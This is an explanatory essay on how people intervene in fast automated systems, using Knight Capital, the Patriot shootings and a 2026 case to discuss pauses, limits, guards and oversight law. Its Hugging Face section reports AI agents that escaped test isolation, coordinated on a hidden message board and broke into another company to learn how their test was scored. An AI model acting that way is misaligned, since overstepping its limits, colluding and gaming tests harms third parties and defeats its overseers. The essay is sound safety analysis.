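Knight Capital was a large US trading firm whose order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how the router went wrong on the morning a new trading service began.

On 27 July, Knight's technicians began installing new code for the service on the router's eight servers, but they missed one. Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* notes that nobody checked the work. The missed server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and orders for the new service switched it on. When Knight still used the function, it sent small orders until the customer's order was filled. Knight had since moved the part that counted filled orders and had not retested the function, which now sent orders without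 a count to stop it.

The market opened at 9:30 am. Over the next 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders, which led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

| Moment | Knight Capital |
|---|---|
| Start of fault | From 27 July 2012: one server lacks the new code |
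| First signal | About 8:01 am on 1 August: the first automatic email about an error |
| Human detection | After 9:30 am; the SEC gives no exact time |
| Correct diagnosis | Some time after a failed repair; the SEC gives no exact time |
| Effective action | About 10:15 am: the router stops sending orders |
| End of harm | Later, once Knight had got rid of the shares |

The first email naming the disused function arrived 89 minutes before the market opened at 9:30, and 96 more came before the opening. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the staff who received them generally didn't read them. The emails contained no warning that the router was about to buy and sell millions of shares, so a reader would also have had to ask why a function that Knight had abandoned nine years earlier was producing errors on the day of a new release. But comparing the code on eight servers probably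 takes much less than 89 minutes, and the fault cost nothing until the market opened.

After the opening, the technology team tried to find and repair the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This was a natural guess because the trouble had started with the new release, and going back to an older version often helps. But the older version contained the disused function, so new orders triggered it on those seven servers as well, and the unwanted trading increased.

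Knight's staff needed a diagnosis only because they were trying to repair the router. Disconnecting it from the exchanges would have stopped the orders whatever the cause. That would also have interrupted service to customers, and Knight had no written procedure for when to accept such an interruption. Because the firm was losing $10 million a minute, the interruption was worth accepting very early.

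Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the router. By the end, the account held positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares bought and shares sold short. At the average rate of accumulation, it would have passed its limit within the first second. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale recommends that other brokers have, among other controls, one that halts a system when it behaves abnormally.

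### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an air defence system with a radar, computers and missile launchers. Its software labels each object the radar finds, for example as an aircraft or a missile. The crew can make each decision to fire themselves or let the system fire automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side, killing three airmen.

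The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March. The British Ministry of Defence published a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry in 2004. As the Tornado came down to land, the Patriot's software labelled it an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew sent an electronic request for identification and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence.

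| Moment | The Tornado |
|---|---|
| Start of fault | Before the encounter: electronic identification isn't working |
| First signal | None that the crew could recognize |
| Human detection | After the shooting |
| Correct diagnosis | By the inquiry, published in 2004 |
| Effective action | None |
| End of harm | The missile hits, and both airmen die |

The crew had a minute, which is long compared with a driver's reaction time, and they used it as they had been trained to. The inquiry found that they had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognizing threats in general, with little attention to the threats in Iraq or to false alarms.

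The crew had almost no way to discover the mistake in that minute. The software's rule for recognizing anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world, making it much broader than the Iraqi threat required. The battery had not loaded the codes for one of the two methods of electronic identification, and the Tornado's equipment for the other had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a neighbouring unit and could not see the wider picture of what was flying.

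Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the inquiry thought the software would have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course. But the crew couldn't know that, and if a real missile had been coming, waiting might have killed them. They had a deadline only because the system had mistaken the aircraft for a missile. Faster reactions would have led them to fire sooner, whereas better information might have kept them from firing.

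On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, describes the case in *Army of None* (2018). The system showed what looked like a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. He did not mean them to fire yet and expected that somebody would still have a chance to say no. But the system was in automatic mode, which removed that step, so it fired by itself once the launchers were ready.

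The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and published a summary in 2005. It found weaknesses in identification, in the sharing of information between systems, and in the Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while their own side flew 41,000 sorties. A rule that lets a system fire quickly at anything resembling a missile is much more dangerous when friendly flights so far outnumber missiles.

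The Board also noted that identification had worked badly in many earlier training exercises and that nobody had fixed it. The people responsible for the equipment had years to correct a problem that the crews had a minute or less to deal with.

### The break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, agents built on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well AI can exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged messages on a board they had improvised and about 700 joined the attack. Many had unsolvable tasks, and they seem to have attacked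 Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

OpenAI published its own technical report in August. This case has two sets of times because each company had its own chance to notice and act. All times are in UTC.

| Moment | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Start of fault | By 26 May: agents get onto the internet through an unintended route | 11 July, 04:38: a server first gives the agents internal data |
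| First signal | About 26 May: a team sees the messages and the internet access | During the weekend of 11 and 12 July |
| Human detection | About 26 May, and again on 27 June after an alert | Early in the week of 13 July |
| Correct diagnosis | 20 July: staff connect the agents with Hugging Face | By 16 July: an AI agent system, owner unknown |
| Effective action | 19 July, 17:37: staff begin stopping the tests | By 16 July: staff remove the intruders and replace credentials |
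| End of harm | After 20 July, during the clean-up | Last recovered action: 13 July, 14:14 |

#### What OpenAI's staff knew

OpenAI's security staff investigated the alert of 27 June and traced it to an ExploitGym run. They saw the agents using an internal software store as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop.

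The agents kept using the store so heavily that it broke down late on 4 July. The next day, staff found that somebody had taken control of it. They opened a security incident, took the store offline and rebuilt it with the known weaknesses blocked. Testing resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt store went into service, agents reached the internet again.

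OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board or grasp its importance when they dealt with the July outage. One team had seen it in May, and the staff on call had seen it in June. Coordination between the teams seems to have failed, leaving the people who could have kept the tests closed without the information.

At 12:03 on 19 July, another alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems. Staff began stopping the tests 5 hours and 34 minutes later. The delay mattered because the agents had gained further access to those systems in the meantime, but the attack on Hugging Face had already been over for six days.

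OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after the break-in, when it knew what to look for. An alert also would not have guaranteed that staff intervened, since those who answered the one in June let the run continue. The timing of OpenAI's response rests on the company's own account. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and read agents' records, but their investigation did not cover the response.

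Satter, Seetharaman and Cai had reported for Reuters, in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, that the two companies first communicated about the attack on or around 20 July. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe.

#### The figure of 105 hours

TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, uses the break-in to argue in an article that human review often comes too late. It counts "roughly 105 hours and 17,600 actions" from when the agents first gained full control of a computer outside the test environment to when the response team cut their access.

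OpenAI's report contains neither number. The count of actions comes from Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The report, as quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions that investigators recovered, from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. That is nearly 108 hours, so TinyFish's figure is about right for the whole campaign, but it is not the time either company had to respond, as the table shows.

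| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First recovered action, 9 July | Last recovered action, 13 July | 108 hours |
| First full control of an outside computer, 9 July | Last recovered action | 99 hours |
| First internal data from a Hugging Face server, 11 July | Last recovered action | 58 hours |
| First command run on a Hugging Face server, 11 July | Last recovered action | 46 hours |
| OpenAI's alert, 27 June | OpenAI begins stopping the tests, 19 July | 22 days |

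The campaign ran on other companies' computers for its first two days, so Hugging Face's staff could not have stopped it then. They had between 46 and 58 hours to intervene, which agrees with their own figure of roughly two and a half days, while OpenAI's staff had about three weeks.

The last recovered action may also not mark when anyone cut access. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for a reason they could not determine, and that the attack then tapered off. Hugging Face may therefore have ended an attack that was already winding down.

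#### How fast was the attack?

On average, the agents took one recorded action every 22 seconds. A person could read a log at that pace for a while, but the few actions that mattered were hard to find. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face's explanation that the successful path was hidden among thousands of failed attempts. Each event looked minor, and staff had to connect events from several systems to see an attack.

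Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI tools first connected the signals and that AI agents then analysed the log in hours instead of the usual days. The first commercial models the staff tried refused the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the staff had to switch to a model on their own computers.

Once the agents could run commands at Hugging Face, they took less than 13 hours to go from one server to administrative control of several groups of servers. Those hours fell on a Saturday evening and night in Europe. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches somebody within minutes, any day of the week.

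### Where the time went

The four cases differ most in how much warning people had before the harm began.

| Failure | Warning before the harm | From the start of the harm to effective action |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 crash | Almost none | About 4.5 minutes |
| Knight Capital | 89 minutes | About 45 minutes |
| Tornado | None that the crew could recognize | No effective action |
| Hugging Face break-in | Almost 2 weeks, at OpenAI | More than 8 days, at OpenAI |

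Human reaction speed was the limit in the last 15 seconds of the 2010 fall. No supervisor could have noticed the change, judged it and got the exchange to stop trading in that time, so an automatic rule had to do it. The F/A-18 case was similar because the system fired before the officer knew there was anything to correct. Even so, the mutual fund company could have set a minimum price for its selling program before starting it, and the Patriot's officers could have chosen another mode.

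The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was also short of time, but a second minute would have helped mainly because the aircraft was about to turn. The crew would still have had the wrong label for the aircraft, no transponder signal from it, and poor communications.

At Knight, the obstacle to intervening changed during the morning. Before 9:30 there was plenty of time, but nobody read the emails. After that, every minute added to the loss, and a quick action based on a wrong diagnosis increased it further. If the losses built up evenly, stopping the router after five minutes would have kept them to about $50 million.

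Faster reactions would have made little difference at OpenAI, where staff had already noticed and investigated the agents' behaviour. If they had responded to the June alert as they did to the one on 19 July, they would have begun stopping the tests nearly two weeks before the break-in. Stopping that run alone would not have prevented the attack, because agents from later runs carried it out. Staff briefly paused the tests in early July, then restarted them without having found every way the agents could get out.

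A person can often stop a system without knowing what is wrong with it, but the problem may still be there when it restarts. The futures market reopened after five seconds without a diagnosis, and it recovered because buyers had returned. When OpenAI's tests restarted, the agents still had the same impossible tasks and another route to the internet. Knight's router would have failed again the next morning if staff had only switched it off overnight.

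We can't tell from these cases how often people fail to stop fast systems in time. The cases are well documented because they went badly, which gave a regulator, a defence ministry or a company under public pressure a reason to reconstruct them. We lack a similar record of successful interventions. A trader who cancels a faulty program after ten seconds may have nothing to report, and no inquiry follows when a missile crew holds fire and the suspected missile turns out to be an aircraft.

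The Patriot's two fatal shootings in 41,000 sorties amount to about one per 20,000 flights, but that rate doesn't measure how reliably crews corrected their machines. To work that out, an investigator would also need to know how many times the software mislabelled a friendly aircraft and the crew held fire. Two such cases would mean the crews caught half the errors, while 200 would mean they caught 99%.

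## Pauses, limits and automatic protection that give people time

Nobody knows how often people catch a fast machine's faults, but designers can make it more likely in several ways, few of which depend on faster reactions. Some give people more time before harm becomes permanent. Others shorten the time a person needs, or let a second machine handle the emergency so that the person has a calmer situation to deal with afterwards.

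### Limits on how fast harm can grow

If harm builds up at a steady rate, then

time available = harm that people can tolerate / greatest rate of harm.

Suppose a company lets a software agent pay invoices and has somebody check the payments once a day. The company can absorb a loss of $50,000. If it caps the agent's payments at $2,000 an hour, a fault can cost at most $48,000 between checks, so a daily check is just frequent enough. Nobody has to predict what the fault will be. But the cap has to cover all the company's agents together. If 100 agents each have their own cap of $2,000 an hour, the company can lose $50,000 in 15 minutes.

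When an error grows by doubling, slowing its growth helps more than reducing its initial size. In the earlier example, the error started at 1% of the harmful size and doubled every 10 s, so people had 66 s before it did permanent harm. Halving the initial error would add one doubling time, or 10 s, while halving the growth rate would double the available time to more than two minutes.

### Actions that people can take back

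Software engineers often install a change on a few machines first and wait before installing it on the rest. The wait lets faults appear while they can do little damage, but it helps only if someone is watching for them. Knight Capital's staff generally did not read the early warnings they received.

Engineers can also make an action reversible. A software agent can save its state and later return to it, but this may not stop the same error from happening again. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. Most of the teams were answering research questions. An AI model read each run and recorded where the error began and what would have removed it. Returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agents would have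 followed again.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state also does not undo its effects on the outside world. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent would not have changed the account's name back. Some restored agents even repeat actions they had already completed, including payments.

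In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, half of the errors began within the first 18% of the run, and the first visible symptom typically appeared two thirds of a run after the error. Anyone who waits for the symptom therefore needs a saved state from much earlier. Because the study covered only failures, its figures don't show how often agents or people correct an error in time.

### Trading pauses

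After the crash of October 1987, US stock exchanges introduced circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices fall too far. The five-second pause of May 2010 was long enough for some buyers to return, and longer halts also give people time to think. According to *Critical Market Crashes*, supporters argue that brokers can use a halt to reach clients and get new instructions or more margin, the money traders deposit against losses.

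Opponents reply that traders who expect a halt will hurry to sell before it begins. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the threshold seems to attract the price. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) traces it to traders' fear of being unable to sell their shares.

The evidence is mixed, and most of it comes from price limits, which forbid trades beyond a set price but don't stop trading altogether. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reports that researchers have reached no consensus. Arak and Cook found that the prices of US treasury bond futures tended to turn back near the limit. A study of 439 Taiwanese stocks in 2000 found a magnet effect at both the upper and lower limits, and another study found one in Korea.

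A pause can go badly, as it did in China in January 2016. A new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes if the main index fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. On 7 January, the index fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening. When trading resumed, it reached 7% within minutes, and the market closed less than half an hour after it had opened. Because the thresholds were only two percentage points apart, anybody who wanted to sell that day had good reason to do so as soon as the pause ended. The regulator suspended the rule from the next day.

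The US thresholds are further apart, at 7%, 13% and 20%. Prices reached the first on four days in March 2020 but did not reach the second. Wider gaps probably help, but the two markets differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate their effect.

*Critical Market Crashes* adds that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in 1987 and still suffered some of the largest losses. Three countries are weak evidence against circuit breakers, since their markets may have fallen for other reasons. The paper's better argument is that large falls often consist of losses on several days in a row. A halt of a few minutes gives people time to deal with a sudden shortage of buyers, but it does little about a fall that continues for days.

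### How long a machine must cope alone

Nuclear engineers set a period during which the plant must be safe without any help from its operators. Germany's safety rules, for example, require automatic systems to handle the first 30 minutes of any accident that a plant's builders have to plan for. Several other countries follow a similar rule.

Under the US standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, designers decide case by case, before the plant is built, whether operators would have enough time to act. They add up the time operators need to diagnose an event, the time they need for each action, and the time the equipment takes to respond. If the total exceeds the time before the plant reaches a safety limit, the designers can't rely on the operators and have to automate the action.

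Under a 30-minute rule, designers must not depend on early action by operators, but operators can still act early. At the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes into an accident. Within another three minutes, the operators had cut back the flow because an instrument misled them into thinking the cooling system had too much water. The system was actually losing water through a valve stuck open, and part of the reactor core melted. The operators had time to investigate, but they overrode the protection before they understood the fault.

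#### Ten seconds to take the wheel

Automatic systems can't keep a car safe for half an hour, so its driver gets much less time to respond. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads without further input from the driver. A United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation, which has been in force since January 2021. The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h and now allows up to 130 km/h.

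When the system meets something it can't handle, it demands that the driver take over and keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver doesn't respond, it stops the car, but it must normally wait at least 10 s after the demand before it begins to do so. The table shows what happens if the car holds 130 km/h for those 10 s and then brakes at 4 m/s², the most the regulation normally allows for such a stop.

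| Time since the demand | What the car does | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Warns the driver and turns off any entertainment on its screens | 0 m |
| 4 s | Strengthens the warning and adds vibration or a similar signal | 144 m |
| 10 s | Begins to stop, at the earliest | 361 m |
| 19 s | Stands still | 524 m |

If a problem is known in advance, such as the motorway exit the car has to take, the system must issue its demand early enough for the car to stop before that point even if the driver doesn't respond. In this example, that means at least 524 m beforehand.

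The driver can use the 10 s to take over only because the system keeps driving during that time. By contrast, the Uber car in Tempe handed over control 0.02 s before impact. The two main exceptions to the 10 s are severe failures, after which the system may begin to stop the car at once, and imminent collisions, when it must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is able to respond. The car must detect at least two kinds of sign, such as blinking or head movements, within 30 s. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 s, it demands that the driver take over. A driver who falls asleep may therefore travel for 45 s before the demand and at least another 10 s before the car begins to stop. Ten seconds is ample time to grasp the wheel but may be too short to work out what the surrounding traffic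 is doing.

### Doing part of the work beforehand

People need less time to intervene if somebody has made some of the decisions in advance. If Knight's staff had had a written rule to disconnect the router once losses passed a certain sum, they could have acted without diagnosing the fault and with most of the decision already made.

In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) recommends an interface that shows selected information about an automated process and suggests ways to intervene. In Herrmann's example of a car that parks itself, the driver might stop the car while a group of small children passes, or steer it herself to keep it off the soil around a tree. She might also let the car keep steering but tell it to turn back sooner, for this manoeuvre only.

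Each of these interventions ends by itself, after a set time or a specific event, and the car then resumes its normal behaviour, so the driver doesn't have to remember to switch it back. That is useful when the person understands the problem and knows it will pass. After an unexplained fault, an automatic restart could be dangerous, as OpenAI found when its tests resumed with another route to the internet still open. The United Nations regulation forbids an automatic restart when a car has stopped because its driver did not respond. The car must not move off until somebody drives it, and the system stays off until the next time the engine starts.

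Herrmann also argues that intervening should be rare. If users have to correct a system again and again, its owner should replace or reconfigure it.

### A guard that acts by itself

Some emergencies leave no time for a person, however well designed the warning. Engineers then often use runtime assurance, in which a simple program stands ready to take over from a complicated one. The computer scientist Lui Sha described an early form in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It has three parts:

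1. A monitor measures the state of the system and predicts what will happen if the main controller carries on.
2. A switching rule takes control away from the main controller while there is still time for a recovery to succeed.
3. A backup controller, simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly, brings the system to a safe state.

The main controller can be a person, a neural network or anything else, because the guarantee depends only on the other parts and the equipment they use.

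The car approaching a wall shows how engineers set the switching rule. At 25 m/s, the car needs 39 m to brake. Suppose the monitor checks the distance ten times a second and the brakes take 0.1 s to respond. The car can travel 2.5 m between checks and another 2.5 m before the brakes respond, so the guard must act when the wall is 44 m away. This gives the driver about 0.6 s to brake first if the wall comes into view at 60 m, and about 3 s if it comes into view at 120 m. A guard that acted much earlier would often take over from drivers who were about to brake anyway, and they might switch it off.

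#### The F-16's collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used a guard of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on F-16 fighters since 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls it upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot.

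Its designers' first priority was that it do no harm, their second that it stay out of the pilot's way, and their third that it prevent a collision. It therefore waits until almost the last moment when a recovery would work, by which time an alert pilot would normally have pulled up. The pilot can override it at any time, which protects against errors in its map but also lets a disoriented pilot cancel a recovery he needs.

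In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness during a hard turn, and his F-16 went into a steep dive. His instructor radioed him to recover, but it was the automatic system that pulled the aircraft out. By the early 2020s, the Air Force and the aircraft's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited the system with saving at least ten pilots. That count comes from organisations with an interest in the system's success, and it leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. Still, in a case like the one over Arizona, the aircraft would almost certainly have crashed without it.

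#### When switching off is not safe

Auto GCAS is a backup that puts the aircraft in a state from which a pilot can keep flying. It doesn't switch anything off, because an aircraft in flight can't be left without control.

Switching off a trading program may also leave the firm at risk. Suppose a program buys $100 million of shares and is about to sell futures of the same value, so that a gain on the futures would roughly offset a loss on the shares. If someone stops it before it sells the futures, a 2% fall in the market costs the firm $2 million, when it would otherwise have lost almost nothing. A better stop procedure would finish selling the futures or sell the shares gradually, and the firm has to choose which before an emergency.

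A car that stops in a fast lane may still not be safe. The United Nations regulation allows lane-keeping systems to operate above 60 km/h only if they can change lanes during an automatic stop, for instance to reach the hard shoulder.

### Guards have goals too

People set a guard's goal in advance, so Wiener's warning about purposes applies to it too. The 737 MAX's MCAS was a protective system, and it did harm because it relied on a false sensor reading. The braking guard in the example could fail in a similar way, because it is set for brakes that take 8 m/s off the speed every second. On an icy road, the brakes might take off only 3 m/s each second. The car would then need 104 m to stop, but the guard would act only when the wall was 44 m away.

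Engineers reply that a narrow guard is much easier to specify and test than the system it protects. The designers of the braking guard have to say what the car must not hit and list what they assume about its brakes, sensors and delays, but they don't have to define good driving. They can test those assumptions on ice, in fog and with a broken sensor.

This is a good reply, but it shows only that thorough testing is possible. Boeing could have tested MCAS this way but left the false sensor reading out of its tests with pilots. Designers can also limit how far, how often and for how long an automatic protection may act, as Boeing did when it revised MCAS.

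There is less agreement about whether a person should be able to override a guard. The F-16's pilot can always override it. Under the United Nations regulation, drivers can normally override a lane-keeping system, but the system may reduce or ignore their input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. It may also delay switching off until an emergency manoeuvre is over. A pilot may know that the map is wrong, but a startled driver who jerks the wheel probably has less information about the next lane than the car's sensors provide.

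The reply is also weaker where people can't define the harm precisely. A program can calculate whether an aircraft will hit a hill more easily than it can judge whether a command from an AI agent is harmful. A filter that makes such judgments may be another complex AI model, whose mistakes are as hard to foresee as the agent's. Denying an agent permission to change any files is closer to a true guard, because engineers can check whether the restriction works without predicting what the agent will try.

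### Checkpoints for AI agents

Many companies restrict their agents in these ways. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams. Among 60 agents in regular or trial use, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Teams set these limits because the tasks are difficult, the agents' plans are unpredictable and long runs take time.

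Waiting for human approval is often a minor inconvenience. Two thirds of the surveyed systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 teams had agents that could work in the background, some of which ran overnight. A pause for approval would be much more awkward for the five teams that needed answers in real time, for instance for agents that talk to customers by voice.

The interviewed teams also limited what an agent could damage between checks. One agent that investigates failures in computer systems can only read data and write a report, and an engineer decides what to change. Other teams let agents make changes in a sandbox, a copy of the system cut off from the real one, and test the result before using it. Only one team let an agent explore without a fixed plan, and it confined that agent to a sandbox.

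Pan and colleagues collected these data between April and November 2025, largely through their own professional networks, and warn against reading the percentages as fixed industry-wide rates. Anthropic found a similar preference for safeguards when it studied agents that customers had built on its models. About 80% of the agents' actions came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. Claude classified the actions but could not see everything the customers had set up.

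Counting steps is a crude way to place a checkpoint. Ten steps may take a few seconds or an hour, and any one of them may be irreversible. A check just before an agent sends a payment or deletes a file gives more protection than a check after every tenth step.

Regular checks do have the advantage of coming early. The longer runs in Wang and colleagues' study had a median length of 33 steps. In a run of that length, an error would typically occur around step 6 and become visible around step 28. A reviewer at step 10 could prevent most of the wasted work, but only by noticing the problem long before it showed in the agent's output. In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A checkpoint that shows reviewers this evidence would help far more than one that only requires their permission to continue.

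### The right to intervene in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems for hiring, policing and medical care. Their providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

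- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware that they may come to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two qualified people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

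These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them shortly before then, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

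Critics object that having the right to intervene doesn't mean people are able to. Gaube and colleagues write that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them any real means to do so.

The objection is only partly fair, because most of Article 14 concerns understanding and judgment. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But unlike the lane-keeping regulation, Article 14 sets no minimum time for a person to respond. It also sets no success rate that overseers must reach. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, even though they had the right and the time to refuse it. A stop button can also bring a system to a safe state only if the system has one.

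Gaube and colleagues propose dividing oversight into at least three layers. In a hospital that uses AI to read brain scans, a radiologist might correct one patient's report while the patient is still waiting. Developers would look for patterns of error across many patients, and a compliance officer could require them to retrain the system. The developers may have weeks to find a fault that a radiologist must spot in minutes, but their findings will mostly protect later patients.
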